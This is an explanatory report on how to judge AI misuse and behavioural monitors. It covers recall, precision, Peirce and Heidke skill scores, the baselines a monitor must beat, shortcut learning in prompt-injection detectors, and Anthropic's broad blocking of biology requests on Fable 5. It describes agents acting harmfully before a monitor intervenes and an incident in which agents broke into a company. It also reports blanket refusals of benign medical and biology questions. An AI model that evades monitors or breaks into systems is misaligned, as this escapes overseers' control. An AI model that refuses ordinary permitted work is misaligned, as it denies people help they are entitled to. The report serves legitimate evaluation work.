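# Judging misuse and anomaly monitors that flag whole high-risk categories

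## What a monitor does, and when a catch counts as skill

Companies that offer large AI models also run automated monitors that read requests, outputs or actions and flag some of them. Some monitors look for misuse, such as a user asking for help with a pathogen or malware. Behavioural monitors look for trouble from the model itself, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) deleting files nobody asked it to delete. Many monitors are classifiers, which sort text into categories they have learned from examples.

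Misuse is concentrated in certain categories of traffic, which this report calls regions. Biology and offensive security, for example, contain far more of it than recipes or holiday plans do, and a company knows this before it reads any conversations. A monitor that flags everything in a region will catch most of the misuse there without distinguishing a weapons project from a homework question. So when a company reports that its monitor caught a dangerous request, the monitor may have detected something specific to that request, which would be evidence of judgement. But the request may also have been flagged only because it fell in a region where the monitor flags everything, and then the catch is evidence only of coverage.

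### Inputs, outputs and what follows a flag

A monitor often reads more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers on the company's most capable public models check every request together with everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

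OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier misuse monitor. A fast classifier first checks only whether a message is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model, trained to reason about safety, determines which part of a list of threats the response falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. OpenAI also runs a behavioural monitor on Astra that reads the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each of a coding agent's tool calls before it runs, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones.

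A monitor usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful requests in a test set when the threshold was set to flag at most 5% of the safe items. A lower threshold would catch more harmful requests but also stop more harmless ones. Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin" of this kind in its cybersecurity classifiers, which block many benign uses because they let through only requests that look very clearly safe.

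Some systems return more than a score. In *SITO*, a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. The service reports whether it detected the harm, how high the risk is, which manipulative tactics are present and what the platform should do. Tuzhykov counted a case as flagged only if the service recommended some action beyond recording the message. A wider definition counts any positive decision as a flag, even one that only leads to a log entry. Using it can only raise the number of catches and the number of false alarms.

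The consequences of a flag vary widely. On the Fable models, a flagged biology request usually goes to a weaker Claude model, which answers it, while an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning is blocked outright. OpenAI's behavioural monitor can pause or end a conversation. Its misuse monitor can also trigger a review of the whole account, sometimes by a person, which may end in restricted access or a ban.

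### The two-by-two table

Every case that passes a monitor is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not. That gives four cells.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | caught | false alarm |
| **Not flagged** | missed | rightly let through |

Four measures come straight out of the table:

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flagged: caught ÷ (caught + missed).
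- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flagged: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + rightly let through).
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that were harmful: caught ÷ (caught + false alarms).
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, whatever the monitor did: (caught + missed) ÷ all cases.

Recall is calculated only from harmful messages and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so making harm rarer does not by itself change either. Precision depends on both groups and can fall sharply when harm is rare. In Tuzhykov's results for English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), the service had a recall of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. About half the test messages were harmful, and precision was 95.7%. If only one message in a hundred were harmful, then among 10,000 messages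 the same rates would mean catching about 93 of the 100 harmful ones and flagging about 426 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Tuzhykov's precision figure for that base rate, calculated from the pessimistic ends of the error margins, is 8.3%.

A monitor's error count also depends on what belongs in the "harmful" column. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, and the scope includes dual-use research, meaning work that could serve good or bad ends. Read literally, that definition makes blocking an honest virologist's dual-use question a correct decision, but the same block is a false alarm if the column holds only real misuse. If the scope covered all of biology, a monitor that flagged all of biology would make no errors. The column therefore has to mean misuse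 when the aim is to test the monitor's judgement.

### Rule R and Monitor M

A hypothetical service handles 10,000,000 conversations, of which 200,000 are about biology. Fifty conversations are misuse, and 45 of those are about biology. The base rate of misuse is one in 200,000 over all traffic and one in 4,444 within biology, so biology is a region in the sense above.

The service can choose between two monitors. Rule R flags every biology conversation. Monitor M reads the biology conversations and flags 4,000 of them based on their content. Neither flags anything outside biology, so both miss the five cases of misuse there.

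| | Rule R | Monitor M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Misuse caught | 45 | 36 |
| Misuse missed | 5 | 14 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 199,955 | 3,964 |
| Recall | 90% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| Precision | 0.0225% (one in 4,444) | 0.9% (one in 111) |

Rule R catches nine cases in ten, and its false positive rate is well under a 5% limit like the one for *Iris Content Guard*. It does this by recognising whether a conversation is about biology, without examining any individual case for harm. OpenAI's two-tier design would work in roughly the same way if the company removed the second tier and blocked whatever the first one passed on.

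Rule R flags all 199,955 harmless biology conversations, but its false positive rate is low because the rate divides that number by nearly ten million harmless conversations, 98% of which were never at risk of a flag. Figures for how often a safeguard triggers have the same weakness. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. By its later account, it was deliberately blocking almost all biology queries at the time.

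Rule R flags every biology conversation, so its precision must equal the base rate. One in 4,444 biology conversations is misuse, and one in 4,444 of the rule's flags is correct. A reader who knows the base rate can tell from this match that the rule has no skill. Monitor M's flags contain a much higher share of misuse, but 110 of every 111 are still false alarms. When harm is this rare, a reader can therefore tell little about a monitor's skill from low precision alone.

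Recall makes Rule R look better than any other metric does, and people often look at it first. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranks fourteen safety classifiers by recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content. The top-ranked classifier, Qwen Guard, caught 84% of the unsafe samples, but by the paper's published counts it also flagged about 46% of the safe ones. A rule that flagged every sample would have ranked first, with 100% recall. The paper's reason for using recall may justify tolerating false alarms, but recall still does not measure how well a classifier tells unsafe samples from safe ones.

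A second benchmark shows that models with nearly the same recall can differ widely in how much benign content they flag. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested models on roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items, because a model that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful items. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B each missed about 8% of the harmful content, but Gemma flagged 27% of the benign content and Llama flagged 85%.

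Developers' own figures can have the same gap. OpenAI's performance table for the monitor on its GPT-5.6 models reports only recall, which was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on deliberately difficult cases. A rule that flagged all biology would have close to 100% recall on the biology cases. OpenAI designed the monitor's second tier to look past the topic, and it may do that well, but recall alone can't show whether it does.

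One remedy is to compare monitors only when they raise the same number of false alarms. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) do this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* because "any monitor catches more by flagging more". They studied monitors that read a language model's internal activity, and set each threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Monitors that read the model's state just before it replied then caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32%. Much of that gain followed the model's own decision to refuse, hence the title. Matching false alarms removes the advantage of flagging more, but a rule can still catch more with the same number of false alarms by flagging a category where misuse is common, without examining any case. The choice of baseline,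 the simple rule that a monitor ought to beat, has to account for this.

### Flagging, discriminating and preventing

"The monitor caught it" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the monitor flagged the case, that it can tell such cases from harmless ones, or that it prevented harm.

The log shows whether a monitor flagged a case, but judging whether it can discriminate takes many cases, including harmless ones. Suppose the service learns that a biology conversation its monitor flagged was misuse. Rule R flags every biology conversation, while Monitor M flagged 36 of 45 misuse conversations and only about 2% of harmless ones. The catch alone is therefore slightly better evidence that the service was running Rule R than Monitor M. A catch counts as skill when the monitor also has a record of leaving most harmless cases in the same region unflagged, as Monitor M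 does.

Tuzhykov's study contains some evidence of this kind. Its harmless cases include 624 legitimate messages on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as genuine warnings from a bank, and the service flagged only eight of them. A rule that flagged messages by topic would have flagged nearly all of them. However, language models wrote all the test messages, and recall fell to 68% on a small set written by a different model family from the rest, so the service may do less well on messages written by people.

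A monitor can also distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones and still fail to flag some of the harmful ones. On messages about gambling harm, the service gave every harmful message a higher risk score than every harmless one, but its rule for acting on those scores failed to recommend action on 14.4% of the harmful messages.

Whether a flag prevents harm depends on what happens after it, and how soon. OpenAI's behavioural monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying it, and the company acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. Even a correct flag may then come too late. A check that runs before each action is more likely to have prevented harm, provided the agent does not find another way to do the same damage. When a flagged user gets an answer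 from a weaker model, the harm prevented depends on how much that model can help.

A claim about prevention is also a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. To support that claim, the tests would have to show that the safeguards fire on the agents' actions early enough, and that the agents would then have been unable to continue. Even a successful test would not show how many harmless security tasks the same safeguards would have stopped.

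A monitor can prevent misuse without being able to tell it from legitimate use. If the service blocks whatever its monitor flags, Rule R stops nine biology cases that Monitor M lets through. If any of the nine could have led to a catastrophe, the company might reasonably choose Rule R and accept angering the users in nearly 200,000 blocked conversations. That would be a reason to block broadly, but it would not be evidence that Rule R can recognise misuse.

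## Why monitors come to flag whole categories

Rule R is exaggerated, but real monitors can behave much like it. Some contain a part that engineers built only to recognise a topic. Others have learned to treat certain words or subjects as signs of misuse because they usually indicated misuse in the training data. Sometimes a company decides to block a whole field, knowing that nearly everyone it stops is harmless.

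### Sorting by topic first

Checking every message with a large reasoning model would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run a cheap filter first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor whose first tier consists of several fast topical classifiers. Some are updated versions of classifiers from earlier models. Others, used on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, work from activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. If any classifier detects biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the content goes to the second tier, a slower model that judges the response itself.

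The first tier sends content on if any one of its classifiers is positive, so it is broader than any of them alone. That is sensible, because a false alarm leads only to one extra check, whereas a missed message never reaches the second tier. In the running example, Rule R could serve as the first tier, passing on 45 of the 50 misuse conversations, and Monitor M as the second, flagging 36 of those 45. Together they would catch 90% × 80% = 72% of the misuse, and no improvement to the second tier could recover the five conversations outside biology. Engineers therefore have good reason to make the first tier as broad as is practical.

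A flag from that tier indicates the topic of a conversation and is not a finding of misuse. A topical classifier that flags both a homework question about cell division and a request for help with a pathogen is working correctly, because both are about biology. In the example, the flag raises the probability of misuse 45-fold, but only to the base rate of the region, which the company knew before it read the conversation. Evidence about the particular user has to come from the second tier.

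The two-tier design ends up flagging a whole category when a company treats the first tier's topical flag as a verdict. The company might block on that flag alone whenever the slower model is unavailable, or count topical flags towards an account's risk score, even though a working biologist would trigger them every day. OpenAI's published recall figures cover both tiers together, so they do not show how much of the recall comes from detecting the topic and how much from judging the request.

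Even the second tier can block a request without detecting bad intent. OpenAI also restricts some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, for people outside its vetted-access programmes, including honest virologists.

### Shortcuts from the training data

A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. If almost every example that mentions anthrax is harmful, the classifier can rely on that word alone, and training doesn't push it to use the rest of the sentence. Tests on more data from the same source won't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

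Prompt injection detectors are one example that has been measured. Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model abandon its instructions and follow an attacker's. The classic example tells the model to ignore what came before. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words that are much more common in such attacks than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise weeded the list, and Li and Liu then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

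In Li and Liu's tests, Meta's PromptGuard flagged 97.1% of real attacks, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary benign text and all but three of the 339 harmless sentences with trigger words. A detector from the company ProtectAI better illustrates a shortcut. It flagged only 14% of ordinary benign text but 43% of the harmless sentences with trigger words. It flagged 49% of real attacks, so its flags barely distinguished those sentences from attacks. When Li and Liu gave it a question about ignoring a warning in some code, its attention weights, a rough guide to which words influence the result, were concentrated on "ignore".

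Li and Liu then looked for the same bias in their own detector by feeding it every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so each one the detector flagged revealed a shortcut. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged words, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. It then let through 87% of the trigger-word sentences, up from 64%, and caught slightly more attacks, so at least in this case the shortcut had not been improving detection.

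Newer models do much better on the same sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates from zero to about 11%. Several models still flagged more sentences as the number of trigger words rose. Granite, the worst affected, went from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. But a low false positive rate is not enough to show that a model can tell attacks from harmless sentences. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 let through nearly all the harmless sentences but also missed 72% of the attacks.

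Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a larger problem when they used prompts from public collections. They trained three detectors and tested them on ordinary prompts, attacks and 872 harmless prompts chosen because they touched on subjects such as security or prompt design. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). It flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test but 31% of the harmless security-related ones, which the F1 score alone would not have revealed.

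Moving the threshold did not fix the false positives. In one training run, about a third of a wider set of hard but harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, where 1 means certain injection, and most of the rest scored below 0.1, so few were borderline. None of the three detectors could reduce its false positive rate on the public prompts to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above.

A plain list of keyword patterns flagged 23% of that wider harmless set but only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test, presumably because people who write about attacks tend to name them. Shire and Kim offer the shortcut explanation only as a hypothesis, since they did not examine how the trained detectors reached their decisions. They chose the harmless prompts to provoke false alarms, so the false-alarm rates are not estimates for everyday traffic.

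The obvious fix is to train on harmless examples that look dangerous. For every harmful subcategory, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) includes an equal number of harmless "mirrors" in its training data, which keep the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible and change only the intent. Such pairs can also test whether a monitor can tell harmful examples from harmless ones. But Shire and Kim's results suggest that the benefits of this training may not carry over fully to other prompts. When they added hard harmless examples to their training data, false alarms nearly vanished on prompts they had written themselves, but a large share remained on prompts from public collections. A developer who tests only on examples written in-house could easily conclude that the problem is solved.

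Some errors that look like shortcuts come from problems with the labels. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) includes false alarms on figurative uses of phrases such as "burn it down", and on prompts that merely mention a sensitive subject. It also attributes a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain much of Shire and Kim's result, because two people independently judged whether 200 of the harmless prompts were benign, and they agreed on 199.

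### Claude Fable 5: blocking biology on purpose

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it redirected most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow approach because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with very risky research, and because the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without having been trained for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

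In August, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, partly because good and bad biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful aims can therefore disguise a dangerous task as routine research. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology. It expected the blocks to frustrate legitimate biologists and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. That judgement depends on the harm false alarms do as well as on the danger of misuse.

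Anthropic illustrates the policy with a diagram that orders requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. The classifier's boundary runs through the benign part, and every request on the harmful side of it goes to the weaker model. These include requests that are very likely harmless, which make up the safety margin. The margin was very wide at launch.

A margin gives some protection against disguise, because a harmful request made to look slightly more innocent may still be blocked. The less accurately the classifier ranks requests by risk, the wider the margin must be, because harmful requests end up scattered among harmless ones and the company has to block more of both to catch them. A margin that covers almost a whole field suggests that Anthropic did not yet trust its classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within that field, which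 fits its statement that it was still refining the classifier.

The revision came on August 6, after Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and allow, to include detailed exceptions for benign uses. It consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% across its products. The change mainly helped people with ordinary health questions and coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

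An 85% reduction helps users, but alone it does not show that the classifier became more discriminating. Suppose the hypothetical service cut Rule R's 200,000 flags by the same proportion, to 30,000. If it dropped flags at random, it would expect to catch about seven cases of misuse instead of 45, and precision would stay at one in 4,444. If it dropped only harmless conversations, it would still catch all 45, and precision would rise to one in 667. Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling benign from dual-use requests, and that it checked that harmful and dual-use content would still generally trigger it. It gave no figure for that check, and readers would need one to tell the two cases apart.

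After this revision, Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, this time because the model was more capable in cybersecurity. It still reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch. On its help page for the Fable models, which now also covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic still describes the blocks as "intentionally broad" and does not recommend the models for professional biology research.

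### How a low overall rate can conceal a blocked field

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, with safeguards triggering in less than 5% of sessions, is compatible with blocking nearly all of biology, because the overall rate is a weighted average:

overall flag rate = (region's share of traffic × flag rate inside it) + (remaining share × flag rate outside it)

For Rule R this is 2% × 100% + 98% × 0% = 2%. A service could flag every session in a field that makes up 4% of its traffic, flag nothing else, and truthfully report a rate under 5%. If that field were biology, a biology student would be blocked in every session about coursework.

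Independent testers soon found low block rates overall and very high ones in some fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI also scored the model twice, once with the weaker model answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the model's score on the overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

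*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous probe, shows the same pattern by subject. It put 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight academic subjects to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish that school biology was more likely to trigger a block than virology. The probe's overall block rate of 36% mainly reflects the choice of subjects, just as the figure of under 5% reflects what Anthropic's users happened to ask about.

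Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these measurements in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, published in July, before the retraining. They tested Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on eight sets of biomedical questions and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Material | Fable 5 refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
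| RareBench | Rare diseases to diagnose from lists of symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist board questions | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with clinical images | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |

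The refusals on these benchmarks add up to the paper's total of 1,945, so there were none on the other two, which both consist of radiology images. The other three models refused nothing on RareBench and almost nothing on the text benchmarks. Difficulty does not explain the pattern either. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or answered wrongly, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models.

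The RareBench prompt had cast the model as a support system for a specialist physician. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed that framing and asked the 1,115 refused questions again, Fable 5 still refused 1,011. The rate varied with the source of the cases, from 49% in a collection where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune disease to 99.7% in one dominated by inherited metabolic disorders. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the counts behind them add up to the 1,011 refusals of the second round.)

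Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm from outside that Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible. They were unsure partly because the launch announcement had led them to expect that refused questions would go to Opus 4.8, and none seemed to. The explanation is that only Anthropic's apps switch models automatically. Customers who use its programming interface, as these researchers did, must set up switching themselves, or a blocked request just stops.

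Anthropic later admitted that it was blocking biology on purpose, which also makes the classifier the most likely cause. But that policy does not explain everything in the table. MedQA sorts its questions by exam stage, and the paper's figures imply that Fable 5 refused only about 30% of the preclinical ones, which cover subjects such as physiology and pharmacology. It is hard to see why such a policy would let most of those through and stop nearly every list of a patient's symptoms. Perhaps the classifier had learned a rather odd definition of biology, in which case a deliberate policy and a learned shortcut both contributed.

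## The simple rules a monitor has to beat

When harm is rare, a rule that requires no judgement can score very well. Weather forecasters learned this in 1884, after Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps spent the spring forecasting whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes, raised 72 false alarms, missed 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times.

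That made Finley right 96.6% of the time. Two months after the results came out, G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Gilbert credited Finley with some skill. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 random tornado forecasts would have been right about 1.8 times (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803). Finley's 100 were right 28 times, about 15 times as often. Gilbert subtracted the 1.8 hits expected by chance from the 28, and also from the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. He then divided the first result by the second to get 0.216, on a scale where random forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 1.

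The philosopher C. S. Peirce published a different answer that November. Peirce imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible prophet on a fraction *i* of occasions and guesses at random on the rest. If the guesses are "tornado" with probability *g*, then:

recall = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *g*

false positive rate = (1 − *i*) × *g*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *i*, so recall minus the false positive rate is the share of forecasts the prophet would have to make to match the forecaster's record. For Finley, this is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523.

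### Skill is relative to a baseline

Both replies compare a forecaster with someone who has no skill. The general form of such a comparison is:

skill score = (score − baseline score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline score)

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) describes the skill score as the gain over a reference forecast, as a share of the gain a perfect forecast would bring. A forecaster who only matches the reference forecast scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

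The choice of baseline can change a skill score from positive to negative. Finley made 2,708 correct forecasts. Random forecasts with the same number of tornado warnings would have produced about 2,656, which gives Finley a skill score of 0.36. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have produced 2,752, which gives a score of −0.86. Finley had some skill at predicting tornadoes, but anyone who wanted only to be right as often as possible would have done better to forecast "no tornado" every time.

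The first of those two numbers is the Heidke score. It applies the general formula to the share of correct decisions, using random flagging at the monitor's own rate as the baseline. M. H. Doolittle derived it in 1888, almost forty years before Heidke. According to Murphy, however, Doolittle thought that averages of such different kinds of forecast were worthless to begin with, and that removing the effect of chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

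Peirce's measure, recall minus the false positive rate, is now called the Peirce score. Three unskilled rules get 0 on both scores: flagging nothing, flagging everything and flagging a random share (on average). Flagging a whole region is not one of these rules. The three get 0 because they flag harmful and harmless cases at the same rate.

### Why the two scores disagree about Rule R

The table applies these measures to the hypothetical service with 10,000,000 conversations and 50 cases of misuse.

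| | Accuracy | Peirce | Heidke | Peirce, biology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 99.9995% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 0.0005% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag 2% at random | 98.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule R | 98.0% | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Monitor M | 99.96% | 0.72 | 0.018 | 0.78 |

Rule R has a higher Peirce score than Monitor M. Each case of misuse caught adds 1/50 to the score, while each false alarm subtracts about 1/10,000,000, so one catch outweighs nearly 200,000 false alarms. Rule R's nine extra catches add 0.18, and its 195,991 extra false alarms subtract 0.02. Flagging one more group of cases raises the Peirce score whenever harm is more common in that group than in traffic as a whole. Harm is by definition more common in a region, so a rule that flags a region and nothing else always gets a positive Peirce score.

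The Heidke score reverses the order because it counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. It also gives the share of errors a monitor avoids compared with flagging the same number of conversations at random. Flagging 200,000 conversations at random would produce about 200,048 errors, and Rule R makes 199,960, or 88 fewer. Flagging 4,000 at random would produce about 4,050, and Monitor M makes 3,978, or 72 fewer. Monitor M therefore avoids 1.8% of the errors and Rule R only 0.04%.

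Forecasters still disagree about which score suits rare events. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue for the Peirce score. They compare two sets of avalanche forecasts with the same number of hits and errors. The set with five false alarms and one miss gets a Peirce score of 0.82, and the set with one false alarm and five misses gets 0.50. Both get a Heidke score of 0.62, although missing an avalanche is usually much worse than giving a false warning. They also object that the Heidke score mixes two incompatible ideas of the best possible performance. A perfect monitor would flag 50 conversations here, but the score corrects for luck as if it would flag 4,000, the number Monitor M flagged.

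By contrast, the verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes the Peirce score as "unduly weighted" towards recall for rare events and says it may be more useful for frequent ones.

Ebert and Milne are right that a miss should usually count for more than a false alarm. But in the Peirce score, the size of the penalty depends on how rare the harm is. If misuse became ten times rarer, each miss would count about ten times as much relative to a false alarm, even though it would do the same damage. The Heidke score weights the two errors equally, which is no better for a company that thinks missing a weapons project is worse than annoying one student with a false alarm. A company that cares about these costs has to state them itself.

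Neither choice of weights solves the problem with Rule R, because both scores use random flagging as their baseline and Rule R beats random flagging. Calculating the score inside the region fixes this. Among biology conversations, Rule R flags all the misuse and all the harmless cases, so its Peirce score is 1 − 1 = 0. Monitor M flags 36 of the 45 misuse cases and 3,964 of the 199,955 harmless ones, so its score is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. Rule R's earlier score of 0.88 came entirely from the difference between biology and other traffic.

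*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes the same problem in meteorology. Many common scores are calculated as if an event were about equally frequent in all the places and seasons being averaged. When it isn't, a forecast can get credit for skill it "doesn't deserve", as Hamill and Juras put it in slides on the work. H. A. Hazen raised a related objection during the Finley affair, that Gilbert's method didn't distinguish between districts where tornadoes were common and districts where they were rare. Some of Finley's fifteenfold advantage over chance may have come just from knowing which districts had more tornadoes.

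A conversation that Monitor M flags is 1,800 times as likely to be misuse as one picked at random from all traffic. Flagging only biology conversations accounts for a factor of 45, which Rule R also achieves. Choosing among biology conversations accounts for the remaining factor of 40, compared with a factor of 1 for Rule R.

### A high area under the curve can come from topic alone

Developers often summarise a monitor's performance with a ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A useless monitor has an area of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The area covers every threshold, so it seems that a rule can't score well just by flagging a lot of cases.

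Rule R has only one operating point, at a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 90%. Straight lines from that point to the two corners of the plot, where a monitor flags nothing and everything, enclose an area of:

(1 + recall − false positive rate) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.90 − 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.94

Comparing pairs of one misuse and one harmless conversation also gives Rule R an area of 0.94. In 88.2% of pairs, the misuse is about biology and the harmless conversation is not, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 11.6%, both conversations are about biology or neither is, so the rule ties them, and half of these pairs count as correct. Monitor M's single operating point gives 0.86 by the same formula, though the area under its full curve could be larger if its scores also rank conversations well at other thresholds. Within biology, Rule R's area falls to 0.5. A monitor with an area of 0.94 on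 mixed traffic may therefore only be detecting biology.

### Six baselines for a monitor report

No single baseline answers every question about a monitor, and most of the useful ones cost almost nothing to run.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Flag nothing | The catches are worth the false alarms, given a stated cost for each |
| Flag everything | The monitor spares enough harmless cases to make up for what it misses |
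| Flag at random, at the same rate | The flags have some connection with harm, perhaps only through the topic |
| Flag the region | The monitor adds something to knowledge of the topic |
| Match keywords | The monitor uses more than vocabulary |
| Ask a general model directly | The specialised monitor improves on a short prompt |

When harm is rare, flagging nothing is very hard to beat on accuracy. A monitor makes fewer errors only if more than half its flags are correct, and neither Finley nor Monitor M comes close. The comparison is more useful when it accounts for how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Monitor M raises 3,964 false alarms to catch 36 cases, so it is better than flagging nothing if a missed case is more than about 110 times as bad as a false alarm. For Rule R, the threshold is about 4,443 times.

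A rule that flags everything is easy to beat in real traffic but surprisingly hard to beat on many benchmarks, where harmful items are common. Harsh and colleagues tested fourteen safety classifiers on a set of samples that was 54.7% unsafe. Flagging every sample would have given an F1 score of about 0.71, higher than eight of the fourteen classifiers. Ebert and Milne point out that F1 isn't corrected for chance, so the same score can be better than chance on one test and worse on another. A monitor that flags nearly everything gets a low Peirce score even when harmful items are common. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything in Hu's benchmark, has a Peirce score of only 0.075.

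The Heidke score uses random flagging at the same rate as its baseline. Some scoring rules for time-series anomalies are so generous that random detectors do well, but for misuse monitors random flagging is usually too easy to beat. According to CAWCR's guide, chance is usually not the best comparison for weather forecasts either, and the long-term average or "no change" may be better. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that forecasts became valuable only when they did better than stating "well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts". The equivalent for a monitor is what the company knew about each category of traffic before it read any conversations.

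The region rule flags every conversation in the region, so a selective monitor can't catch more misuse there. One fair way to compare the two is to give them the same number of flags. If the service flagged 4,000 biology conversations at random, it would expect to catch 0.9 cases of misuse, while Monitor M catches 36. Where regions differ in risk, the baseline should also account for the harm the company expects in each, since flags in the most dangerous region would catch more.

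Comparing a monitor with keyword matching tests a narrower suspicion, that an expensive model has learned little more than a word list. Harsh and colleagues suspected this of Llama Guard because it missed 19% of the unsafe samples in explicit categories but 83% in implicit ones. They did not check directly by running a word list on the same samples. Losing to a keyword list is a bad sign for a monitor. Such lists can be easy to beat, though, since the keyword patterns in Shire and Kim's tests caught very few attacks.

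### Asking a general model

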